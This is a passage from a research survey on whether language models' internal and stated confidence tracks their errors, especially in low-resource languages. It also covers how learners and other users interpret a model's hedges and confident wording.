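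| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| ECE after recalibration | 0.07 | about 0.05 |
| Coverage at the model's English error rate | 100% | 7.6% |
| The same, if confidence ranked answers perfectly | 100% | 50.8% |

Suppose a developer wants a model's error rate in Wolof to be no higher than in English, and sets the lowest confidence cut-off that achieves this. With cut-offs chosen this way, the models could answer an average of 7.6% of the questions across the African languages, or 38 out of 500.

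Perfect ranking would not bring coverage to 100%, because the models got too many answers wrong. Out of 100 African-language questions, a typical model gets 35 right. If it ranked those 35 first, it could also give 16 wrong answers before its error rate reached the 31% it has in English, so it would cover 51 questions. Low accuracy therefore removes about half of the coverage, and poor ranking removes most of the rest.

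Coverage was highest in Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% in most of the languages. Even these figures are a bit higher than a developer should expect, because Grimbly chose the cut-offs after seeing which answers were right, and a developer would have to choose them in advance.

Self-consistency did no better. For the three models that Grimbly tested with both 10 and 40 samples per question, coverage at the English error rate was zero with both sample sizes, and the extra samples raised AUROC by at most 0.024. Each sample was a single letter without reasoning, so the results may understate what the method can do.

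Grimbly also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, which is the figure users see. In English, stated confidence was as well calibrated as token probability, with an ECE of 0.23 for both. In the African languages it was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.56 against 0.43 for token probability, and its AUROC was only 0.55. However, asking for a percentage also changed some answers, and the models picked the same option under both prompts only 73% of the time. On a second benchmark, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the two measures differed little in calibration. Terranova and colleagues also compare internal and stated confidence, in seven languages.

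### Why rescaling can't help her choose

Grimbly recalibrated the model's confidence in the African languages with Platt scaling, fitting an S-shaped curve from confidence to actual accuracy on half of the questions and applying it to the other half. As the table shows, this cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05, but coverage on that other half at the English error rate stayed at 7.5%.

Recalibration didn't change coverage because its curve always rises, which keeps the answers in the same order. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to its word for "river", 90% to "sister-in-law" and 80% to "borrow", and recalibration lowers these to 45%, 38% and 30%. A learner who keeps only the word with the highest confidence picks "river" in both cases, even if the model invented that word. Any cut-off on the new scale keeps the same words as some cut-off on the old one.

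Rescaling can help a student compare a model's reliability across subjects. Grimbly fitted a separate curve for each language, so answers in two languages that both started at 90% could end up with very different probabilities. If a developer did the same for questions about French and Cree, a student of both would learn which language's vocabulary list to trust less. She still wouldn't know which Cree words were wrong, and the developer would need a set of Cree questions with trusted answers to fit the curve.

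A model can also have a low ECE when it knows very little. *Beyond the Final Layer* reports that LLaMA3 had an ECE of 8% in Yoruba and 14% in French. But it got only 27% of the four-option Yoruba questions right, when guessing would get 25%, and its AUROC was 0.58. In French it got 51% right, with an AUROC of 0.71. LLaMA3 was well calibrated in Yoruba mostly because it was nearly always guessing and had low confidence in nearly every answer, which makes it a real example of Model B. A developer who ranked languages by ECE would wrongly conclude that the model served Yoruba speakers better than French speakers.

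### Harder questions or weaker confidence?

The gap between 0.82 and 0.60 could mean that a model's confidence tracks its errors less well in African languages. It could also mean that the questions are harder for the model in those languages, and that confidence tracks errors poorly on hard questions in any language. Grimbly tried to separate these explanations by scoring the difficulty of each English question as the share of 5,226 other models that got it wrong.

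Confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well on hard English questions. On the hardest tenth, English AUROC was 0.54, lower than the 0.60 for all the African-language questions. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy matched accuracy on the African-language questions, the AUROC gap between English and the African languages nearly disappeared.

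Grimbly got a different result after sorting the English questions into ten bands by difficulty and comparing English and African AUROC within each band. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on how difficulty was scored and the bands were weighted.

That is suggestive but inconclusive evidence of weaker confidence. "Equal difficulty" here means equal difficulty in English, and the models still got fewer African-language questions right in almost every band. In the easiest four bands, the difference was around 50 percentage points. A question that is easy in English may be very hard for the same model in Ewe, so Grimbly concludes that the data cannot separate weaker confidence from greater difficulty.

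Whichever is correct, confidence ranks answers well where a model gets most of them right, but poorly where most are wrong. Across 287 combinations of model and language, AUROC rose with accuracy along roughly a single curve. Confidence is therefore least informative in sparse-data subjects, where the learner most needs it.

Larger models did not close the gap between English and the African languages. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages, so the reliability of the models' confidence improved more in English. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, and their confidence should be a better guide in languages they have learned, but this trend gives no reason to expect much improvement in the others.

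### Confidence without accuracy

Part of the problem comes from training after pretraining. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on instruction data in high-resource languages and tested them before and after on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. Confidence rose even in languages that were not in the tuning data, while accuracy rose little or not at all. In Yoruba, one of these languages, confidence rose but accuracy stayed the same.

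The effect was largest in Gemma2-2B, the smallest model. Across 42 languages, one round of tuning raised its accuracy from 33% to 37% but also raised its ECE from 0.05 to 0.32. The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B rose much less, from 0.02 to 0.07. On the second benchmark, which covers 29 languages, the ECE of Mistral 7B fell slightly after tuning. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration* found a related effect, in which instruction tuning pushed token probabilities towards the extremes and made them less reliable as measures of uncertainty.

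Huang and colleagues' remedy is label smoothing. In ordinary training, the model gets the best score by giving 100% to the token in the example and nothing to any other. Smoothing takes a small share β of the target away from that token and spreads it evenly over all K possible tokens:

target for the correct token = 1 − β + β/K

target for every other token = β/K

With β at 0.1 and only four possible tokens, the target would be 92.5% for the correct token and 2.5% for each of the others. Training on these targets no longer rewards a model for raising its confidence to 100%. Smoothing lowered Gemma2-2B's ECE on the 42 languages from 0.32 to 0.04 and Llama's from 0.07 to 0.03, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also required no data in the low-resource languages, which keeps a developer's costs low.

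Smoothing is only a partial remedy, though. On the 29-language benchmark the gains were smaller, and Llama's ECE fell only from 0.159 to 0.153. The main results cover accuracy and calibration but not AUROC, so they don't show whether smoothing makes a model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Confidence from earlier layers

Rescaling adjusts the model's final probabilities, but earlier layers contain other information. *Beyond the Final Layer* tested whether that information gives better confidence scores, using eight model families and over 100 languages. The questions were again multiple choice and written in the languages being tested.

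All eight model families separated right answers from wrong ones better in English than in other languages, by between 0.06 and 0.16 AUROC. AUROC was also higher in languages with more text on the web. But the models' confidence erred in different directions. Outside English, LLaMA3 was underconfident, with average confidence of 36% and accuracy of 43% across the test. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident everywhere, with average confidence of 77% and accuracy of 49%. A rule such as "subtract 30 points for a rare language" would therefore improve Aya's calibration and worsen LLaMA3's.

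The researchers got a confidence score from each earlier layer by applying the model's usual output step to that layer's activations and measuring the probability of the answer the model eventually chose. In English, calibration improved with each layer through the last. In most other languages, it was best somewhat before the end, from about layer 24 of 32, and then got worse. The researchers think the last layers adapt the output to English, which dominates the training data, at the expense of other languages.

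For each language, their best method finds the layers that are better calibrated than the final layer and averages those layers' probabilities. This leaves the answers unchanged but can change their ranking by confidence, because two layers may rank the same answers differently. For LLaMA3, the method raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73 and cut ECE from 22% to 6%. For a 70-billion-parameter version, AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.79, a gain that would matter to someone choosing between answers. For Aya, ECE fell by half but AUROC stayed at 0.68.

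The method needs some questions with known answers in each language to choose the layers. The researchers also tried an automatic selector that did not require the language to be specified. On a set of maths problems, this selector halved the ECE outside English but increased it in English from 15% to 20%.

The pattern also held for free text, where LLaMA3's calibration error was about twice as high outside English. On the Bengali maths problems, ECE was 66% at the last layer and under 2% at layer 23. But LLaMA3 solved only 18% of those problems, so a layer that behaved like Model B and gave every answer about 18% confidence would score just as well.

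### Probes and fabrication detectors

If a probe trained on one language worked in others, it could help where nobody has an answer key. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on a model's short free-text answers to French questions, then applied it to the same model's answers in five other languages. For Qwen3 8B on one set of questions, AUROC was 0.82 in French and Spanish, 0.80 in Russian, 0.73 in Polish, 0.70 in English and 0.64 in Japanese.

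The Japanese result is the most informative. A probe trained on Japanese reached about 0.87, so the model's internal activity contained a strong signal that the French probe did not detect. A simple length-corrected token probability also did better than the French probe, at 0.81, but it greatly overestimated accuracy. On a second set of questions, the French probe scored between 0.72 and 0.75 in all five languages.

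None of the six languages is low-resource, and Kyriakou and colleagues expect the probe to do worse in languages that are less closely related to French or rarer in training. They also tested only two models, both with 8 billion parameters. The study is good evidence that some internal signs of error are shared across languages, but not that these signs exist in a language that barely appears in the model's training data.

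Datta and colleagues came closer to that situation by testing detectors of fabrication in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They classed the last two as resource-poor, although both are widely spoken. Many of the questions were about obscure facts, such as the capital of Irion County in Texas. LLaMA 70B correctly named Mertzon in English and German, but named other places in Hindi and Bengali.

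Their best detectors were probes trained on answers in the same language. On the questions about capitals, the average accuracy of four models fell from 77% in English to about 28% in Bengali, while the average AUROC of one such detector fell only from 0.79 to about 0.74. The models' internal activity therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones nearly as well in Bengali as in English. This is the strongest evidence that internal signals remain useful when accuracy drops sharply, and it goes against the curve that Grimbly found for token probability.

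The advantage was much smaller on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 42% in Bengali, and AUROC fell from 0.80 to about 0.66. Both lost about half of their margin over chance, which is 25% accuracy on four-option questions and an AUROC of 0.5, although accuracy itself fell by a larger percentage than AUROC.

The detectors also depended on training data in the target language. When Datta and colleagues trained one only on English answers about capitals, its average AUROC was around 0.56 in Bengali and 0.52 in Urdu, hardly better than chance. Adding training examples from all five languages raised the averages to about 0.71 and 0.67.

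There are two likely reasons why this result differs from the success of the French probe. First, Spanish and Russian are closer to French than Urdu is to English. Second, Datta and colleagues trained their detectors on the last layer, whereas Kyriakou and colleagues combined all the layers and found that the middle ones, which are less tied to any particular language, mattered most. A middle-layer probe might therefore transfer better to Urdu, and it would be worth testing.

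### Reasoning in English

A model can also reason in English to answer a question written in a low-resource language. Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of measuring uncertainty on multiple-choice questions in 22 languages in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*. When they told the models to reason in English but left the questions in the original language, the gap between low- and high-resource languages closed. They conclude that the models mostly understand the low-resource languages but have trouble writing in them.

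Their results also suggest that Grimbly's comparison of internal and stated confidence may not hold for larger models. Token probabilities worked better than stated confidence in small models but worse in large ones.

Other evidence suggests that understanding is also a problem. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning model that was unsure what the wording of a Swahili question meant. It considered several interpretations in its working, then gave a confident final answer that mentioned none of them. The evidence from Grimbly's translation experiment is mixed. Translation closed only about a quarter of the AUROC gap at equal difficulty, but bad translations may partly explain that, and the models answered without reasoning.

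The learner can't gain much from any of this, because she already asks her questions in English. But unlike the people in these studies, she wouldn't need a probe that works across languages, so a developer could train one on the plentiful English questions with known answers. The probe would have to work across subjects, from facts that the training text covers well to the vocabulary of a language that the text covers poorly. For grammar, the multiple-choice questions that Arčon and colleagues built from the linguistic atlas would make a convenient first test.

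## How well does the confidence a model states track its errors?

The learner sees only the confidence that a model states in its reply. This stated confidence may not match the truth, the model's internal signal, or the tone of the surrounding sentence.

Suppose the user asks how to say "she saw" in the language she is learning, and the model replies, "It's definitely *tamenik*. Confidence: 70%." The word and the numbers below are invented.

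| What the 70% should match | What a researcher finds | The failure |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | Of 100 verb forms given at 70%, 20 are right | The number is far too high |
| The internal signal | The model gives *tamenik* in 3 of 10 attempts | The number hides the model's own inconsistency |
| The wording | Readers take "definitely" to mean about 95% | The reply contradicts itself |

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. If the model wrote "probably" instead of "definitely", the wording would match the number, but the number would still be wrong. A model can also be consistent without being correct, and correctness matters most to the user. If it gives *tamenik* in ten attempts out of ten and says that it is certain, the number, the wording and the internal signal agree, but the word may still not exist.

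### Early findings

According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 in 2022 to express its confidence as a probability, such as "61%". In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability in chatbots trained on human feedback. They report that Claude 2's stated confidence was consistently better calibrated than its token probabilities, while Claude 1 was worse at stating its confidence than the GPT models were.

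Later results were less encouraging. According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models did better. The link between stated confidence and token probability was also unreliable. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) reports that for one GPT model, the two clearly rose together on one set of questions but were almost entirely unrelated on another.

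Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked GPT-3.5 factual questions in a range of languages, including low-resource ones. It performed markedly worse in the lower-resource languages, but it expressed exaggerated confidence in all the languages.

### Seven languages and four signals

Terranova and colleagues made a much more detailed comparison. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. Each model answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in every language, and the researchers took four measures of its confidence:

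- the token probability of the letter it chose
- its self-consistency over ten attempts
- a percentage that it stated with the answer
- a hedge that it stated with the answer, such as "possibly c"

To score a hedge, the researchers had to turn it into a number. They had GPT-5 mini write answers in each language with varying degrees of confidence, and recruited ten native speakers per language to read 80 of them. For each answer, the readers gave the lowest and highest chance of being right that the wording seemed to convey. The researchers turned these ranges into a spread of probabilities for each phrase, and assigned new hedges the spreads of the most similar phrases.

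Token probability was the best calibrated of the four signals and the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Self-consistency came next, then hedges, and stated percentages were the worst calibrated. The models favoured multiples of five and sometimes stated a confidence below 25%, even though the best of four options must have at least a 25% chance of being right.

Asking for a hedge seemed to make the model's token probabilities less well calibrated. When the model gave only a letter, the expected calibration error of that letter's token probability averaged 0.11. It rose to 0.28 when the prompt also asked for a hedge and supplied five examples, though the examples themselves may explain part of the increase.

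Instruction tuning generally made internal confidence signals, token probability and self-consistency, better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated. This fits the rise in confidence that Huang and colleagues found after tuning. Stated confidence, however, became better calibrated. Terranova and colleagues attribute this to the need to follow instructions and produce the requested format. A developer who looks only at stated confidence could therefore see calibration improve and miss that it got worse internally.

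The models were best calibrated in English, although the difference from French was not statistically significant. They were also more accurate in English, but that explains only part of the calibration gap, since language still predicted calibration after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

The learner's question has no answer options, so a smaller test that removed them is closer to her situation. The researchers put 500 questions per language to five models. Hedges now had a lower ECE than token probability averaged over the whole answer (0.49 versus 0.54), reversing the earlier order. But neither signal would help her choose which answers to keep, because the AUROC was barely better than chance for both hedges (0.56) and token probability (0.55). The models got only about a quarter of the questions right.

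None of the seven languages is low-resource, let alone as poorly documented as a language with a few dozen speakers. Stated percentages were also less well calibrated than token probabilities in Grimbly's results for African languages, so the ranking on multiple-choice questions may hold more widely.

### What readers take a hedge to mean

Native speakers of different languages read the hedges differently. On average, Italian speakers placed the AI's confidence between 47% and 69%, English speakers between 39% and 61%, and Japanese speakers between 34% and 60%. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest phrases, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest ones. GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, so some of these differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers. The groups were also small, with seven to ten people in each after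 the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks.

People who shared a language also disagreed. For 11% of the phrases, the readers' ranges did not all overlap. English speakers disagreed about "I guess d", and Japanese speakers disagreed about several phrases with two hedges, including one that means "I can't assert it, but it may be a".

Any model can match its wording to a number only roughly, because people interpret the same phrase differently. Even if its internal confidence in *tamenik* is exactly 30%, no English phrase means 30% to everyone.

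### Fifteen commercial models in English

Larger models can do much better, at least in English. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions that they had written and kept private. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that its answer was right. There were 50 questions in each of four categories:

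- spatial reasoning
- exact calculation
- words at particular places in well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter
- facts that the model had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

They scored the models with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

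The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so the measure penalizes confident errors heavily. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% can expect a score of 0.1875.

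| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 83% | 0.09 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 71% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 | 77% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55% | 0.34 |

The human baseline is one volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing at 25%, even though all five got more than half of the questions right. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, came last by a wide margin.

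The Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro ties for first place partly because it got the most questions right, and its ECE is a little higher than GPT-5's.

The best models were slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. They tended to state 25% confidence and were right more often than that. This is only partly reassuring, because a question about the colour of a kiosk can be recognised as unanswerable from its wording alone, whereas a question about a Cree verb looks answerable. The questions about words in books are a closer parallel, because each has one arbitrary answer that the model either learned or didn't, and Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on them.

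Stated confidence can also rank answers very well when the subject is familiar. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 English trivia questions. After the researchers accounted for mistakes in the answer key, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for one model and 0.94 for the other. Using each answer's agreement with three further attempts instead gave AUROCs of only 0.77 and 0.79, partly because the models repeated some errors every time.

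The models made only nine and eight errors, so these estimates are rough. Stated confidence also moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average when the researchers reworded their request for it but kept the answers fixed. A learner who kept only the answers with stated confidence above 80% would have changed her decision on 4% to 9% of them.

### Does the wording match the internal signal?

Most replies contain no percentage, so the wording has to convey all of the model's confidence. Researchers call wording faithful if it matches the internal signal. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score each claim like this:

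faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone, as estimated by another model. Internal confidence is the share of 20 further answers that do not contradict the claim. In the invented reply, the wording "definitely" gives the claim a decisiveness of 0.95, but *tamenik* has an internal confidence of 0.3, so faithfulness is 0.35. If the model had written "I'm really not sure, but it may be *tamenik*", and readers took that to mean 30%, faithfulness would be 1 even if the word were wrong.

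The researchers scored each set of questions by giving every level of internal confidence equal weight, so a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Without special instructions, the GPT and Gemini models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged, even when their answers varied. Telling the models to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, but most stayed below 0.6. The models sometimes hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones as fact.

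*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in 16 models, then looked for better instructions. The most effective prompts told the model that it was highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. On a set of questions with many about obscure people and things, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a plain request to hedge and 0.75 with the new prompts. Human judges preferred the replies to the new prompts 83% of the time. All the tests were in English.

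They also found that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can make wording less faithful. One method, which guides the model to set out facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence, cut GPT-4o mini's score on the same questions from 0.57 to 0.21. Developers who bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy therefore can't assume that it will also match the model's internal signal better.

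A hedge might still be useful if a model used it in its own consistent way, because a learner could get used to a tutor whose "perhaps" always meant 80%. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contained it, then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. The predictions were off by an average of 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset, and 12 to 29 points on questions from a different one.

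Different hedges also had similar averages, so a model's choice between "probably" and "I think" gave little information. The researchers counted "no hedge" as a hedge, which made the order of hedges from weak to strong look more stable across datasets. Without it, the rank correlation for the model Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A learner would probably learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it picks.

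Models that reason before answering have the same problem. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that training a model to reason did not in itself make its wording more faithful, and that prompts that had helped other models mostly failed. They also found that estimates of a model's "internal confidence" depend heavily on the method used. On one set of expert questions, three methods put QwQ-32B's average confidence in its reasoning steps at 61%, 70% and 82%. Faithfulness scores rely on these estimates, so an unreliable estimate makes the score unreliable too.

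Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that faithful wording is still the right goal because it is achievable. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, which depends on the model and not on the facts. They call the confident errors that would remain "honest mistakes", which developers can fix only by giving the model more knowledge.

Faithful wording would help the learner with invented words that change each time the model answers, but not with an invented word that the model gives every time, because the model would present that word as certain. There may be many such mistakes in a subject with little data.

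### A report or an imitation?

Some researchers think that a model stating its confidence is only imitating how people talk about confidence, while others think that it is reporting an internal state. If it is only imitating, there may be no such state that better prompts could get it to report.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a rival kind of model, states that a language model has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right".

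In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), researchers inserted phrases such as "I'm 90% sure it's" before a model's answer. With that phrase, the model got 57% of trivia questions right. In 21 of 28 comparisons, it gave the correct answer a lower probability after a phrase with 100% than after one with 90%. This experiment is often used to argue that models imitate the confidence expressed in their training text, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* links the results to such mimicry. Because the researchers chose the numbers, the experiment shows that these phrases influence a model's answers, but it is weaker evidence about the numbers a model chooses for itself.

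When simply asked for a percentage, small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state nearly the maximum over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). Because the percentage rarely changes, it carries little information about the model's state.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for the other side in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They examined the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a question and its own answer, then a line break, then a request for its confidence. A model's activity at any point in a text cannot depend on later text, so anything present at the line break must have formed before the request.

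When the researchers copied the activity at the line break from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying in the other direction raised it. In another experiment, they blocked the model's direct access to the question and answer as it stated its confidence, and this made little difference. The model was evidently using an assessment it had already stored.

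This assessment reflected more than token probability. Activity at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while several measures of token probability combined explained 10%. The researchers found broadly similar results in two other models, one of which reasons before answering.

According to *Don't Ask* (2026), Comsa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspection only if the state it describes causes the report. The copying experiment seems to meet that condition, though Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection in any stronger sense.

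Stated confidence can contain information that is missing from the rest of a reply. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers interfered with the internal computation of eight open models in some trials and asked them to report any change. Qwen2.5-7B reported no change every time, but its confidence tended to be higher when that report was true (AUROC 0.65). Only one other model's confidence predicted better than chance whether its report was correct.

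Both views could be partly right, because a model's stated confidence can reflect a real internal state that is a poor guide to its errors. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia, slightly below the 0.75 for its token probability, even though the stated confidence drew on more information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also cites Miao and Ungar, who found one direction in a model's internal activity that tracks correctness and another that tracks stated confidence. The two directions were at right angles, so a change along one need not affect the other.

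A model's stated confidence may also track its errors differently in words than in numbers. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as which of three boxes holds a pencil. When the clues did not settle the answer, the model was wrongly certain in 14% of cases if it answered in words such as "is" or "might", 27% if it could reply "I don't know", and 80% if it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. So in at least 66% of these puzzles, its wording was suitably cautious but its rating was the maximum.

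The researchers traced the model's cautious words to a small group of internal features. Without these features, the model sounded certain by default. Strengthening 20 of them corrected 32 of 34 answers with overconfident wording and 30 of 82 cases where the model should have said "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 numerical ratings. In this model, hedges depended on an internal sign of uncertainty that hardly affected the numerical ratings.

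None of these experiments tested models on the vocabulary or grammar of a small language. Researchers could repeat the Gemma experiment with words from a Cree dictionary and compare the model's internal activity after right and wrong answers. If the activity looks the same, the model has no internal signal that separates them, and asking it to be more honest about its confidence won't help the learner.

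## What does a listener who cannot check make of stated confidence?

Even if a model puts a useful internal signal into words, the learner still has to interpret those words. Experiments since 2024 show that confident wording strongly affects people and that people who don't know a subject are poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Judging an answer by how it reads

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 native English speakers each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered hard multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia. The researchers also measured the models' internal confidence, which the participants never saw.

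The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did little better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities, so the explanations left out most of the information in those probabilities about which answers were wrong.

On the exam questions, participants also gave their own answers after reading the model's. Across the whole study, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Much like the learner, they knew too little to improve on what they read.

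The other 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had varied in confidence and length. Participants were most confident in an answer when the explanation said "I am sure", less when it said "I am somewhat sure", and least when it said "I am not sure". But they were also more confident when the explanation was longer, and the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare answer with a statement of confidence). A vocabulary entry with an etymology and an example sentence will probably look more trustworthy than a bare word, even if the model invented all of it.

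Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model with better wording by keeping only the cases in which the stated confidence matched the internal confidence. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own exam answers were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong doesn't reveal the right one, but it would still help the learner, who can leave a doubtful word out of her notebook.

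### What people do when a model hedges

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for different opening phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", although few writers would choose carefully between those two.

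A plain statement also conveys confidence. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou note in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) that people rely on answers with no expression of confidence even more than on emphatic ones. A list of words given without comment therefore conveys confidence too.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges lead to better decisions. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of those groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

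| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those without the AI, though this was a hard test because the AI was wrong half the time.

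The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The gain probably came from hedges making people check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The learner has nothing to search, and if she responds to random hedges by dropping the hedged words, she drops right and wrong ones at the same rate, so her notebook is no more accurate than before.

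Participants were also less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person, rating their willingness at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges.

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language of the lesson. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people for each of three language pairs (English with French, German or Japanese). Participants saw trivia questions with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on emphatic openings 55% of the time in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese.

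People also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedges more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, but readers seem to allow for this by giving the hedges less weight. A developer who tunes a Cree tutor's hedges on English-speaking students therefore can't assume that they will work for Japanese-speaking ones.

### Lessons that contain errors

Studies of tutoring are closer to the learner's situation than quiz studies, whose participants don't have to learn anything. In the statistics study with planted errors, participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, and those who trusted the chatbot less did better, according to Stevens News. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots did worse. Participants who knew less statistics at the start had a larger drop in practice scores. Li and colleagues also found that undetected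 errors reduced self-efficacy, a person's belief in her own ability to succeed, so a student may blame herself for the chatbot's mistakes.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the trial, the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases with no AI, a reliable AI or an authoritative but flawed one. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. Students given misleading explanations were also not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

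Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study, led by Orson Xu, that found a similar imbalance when nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions. For laypeople, the AI's explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations help on balance only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time, and a model that gets 40% of a vocabulary list right is well below that.

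Experienced physicians were much less affected, but even they deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. The learner always sees the model's answer first, because she has no view about the word for "borrow".

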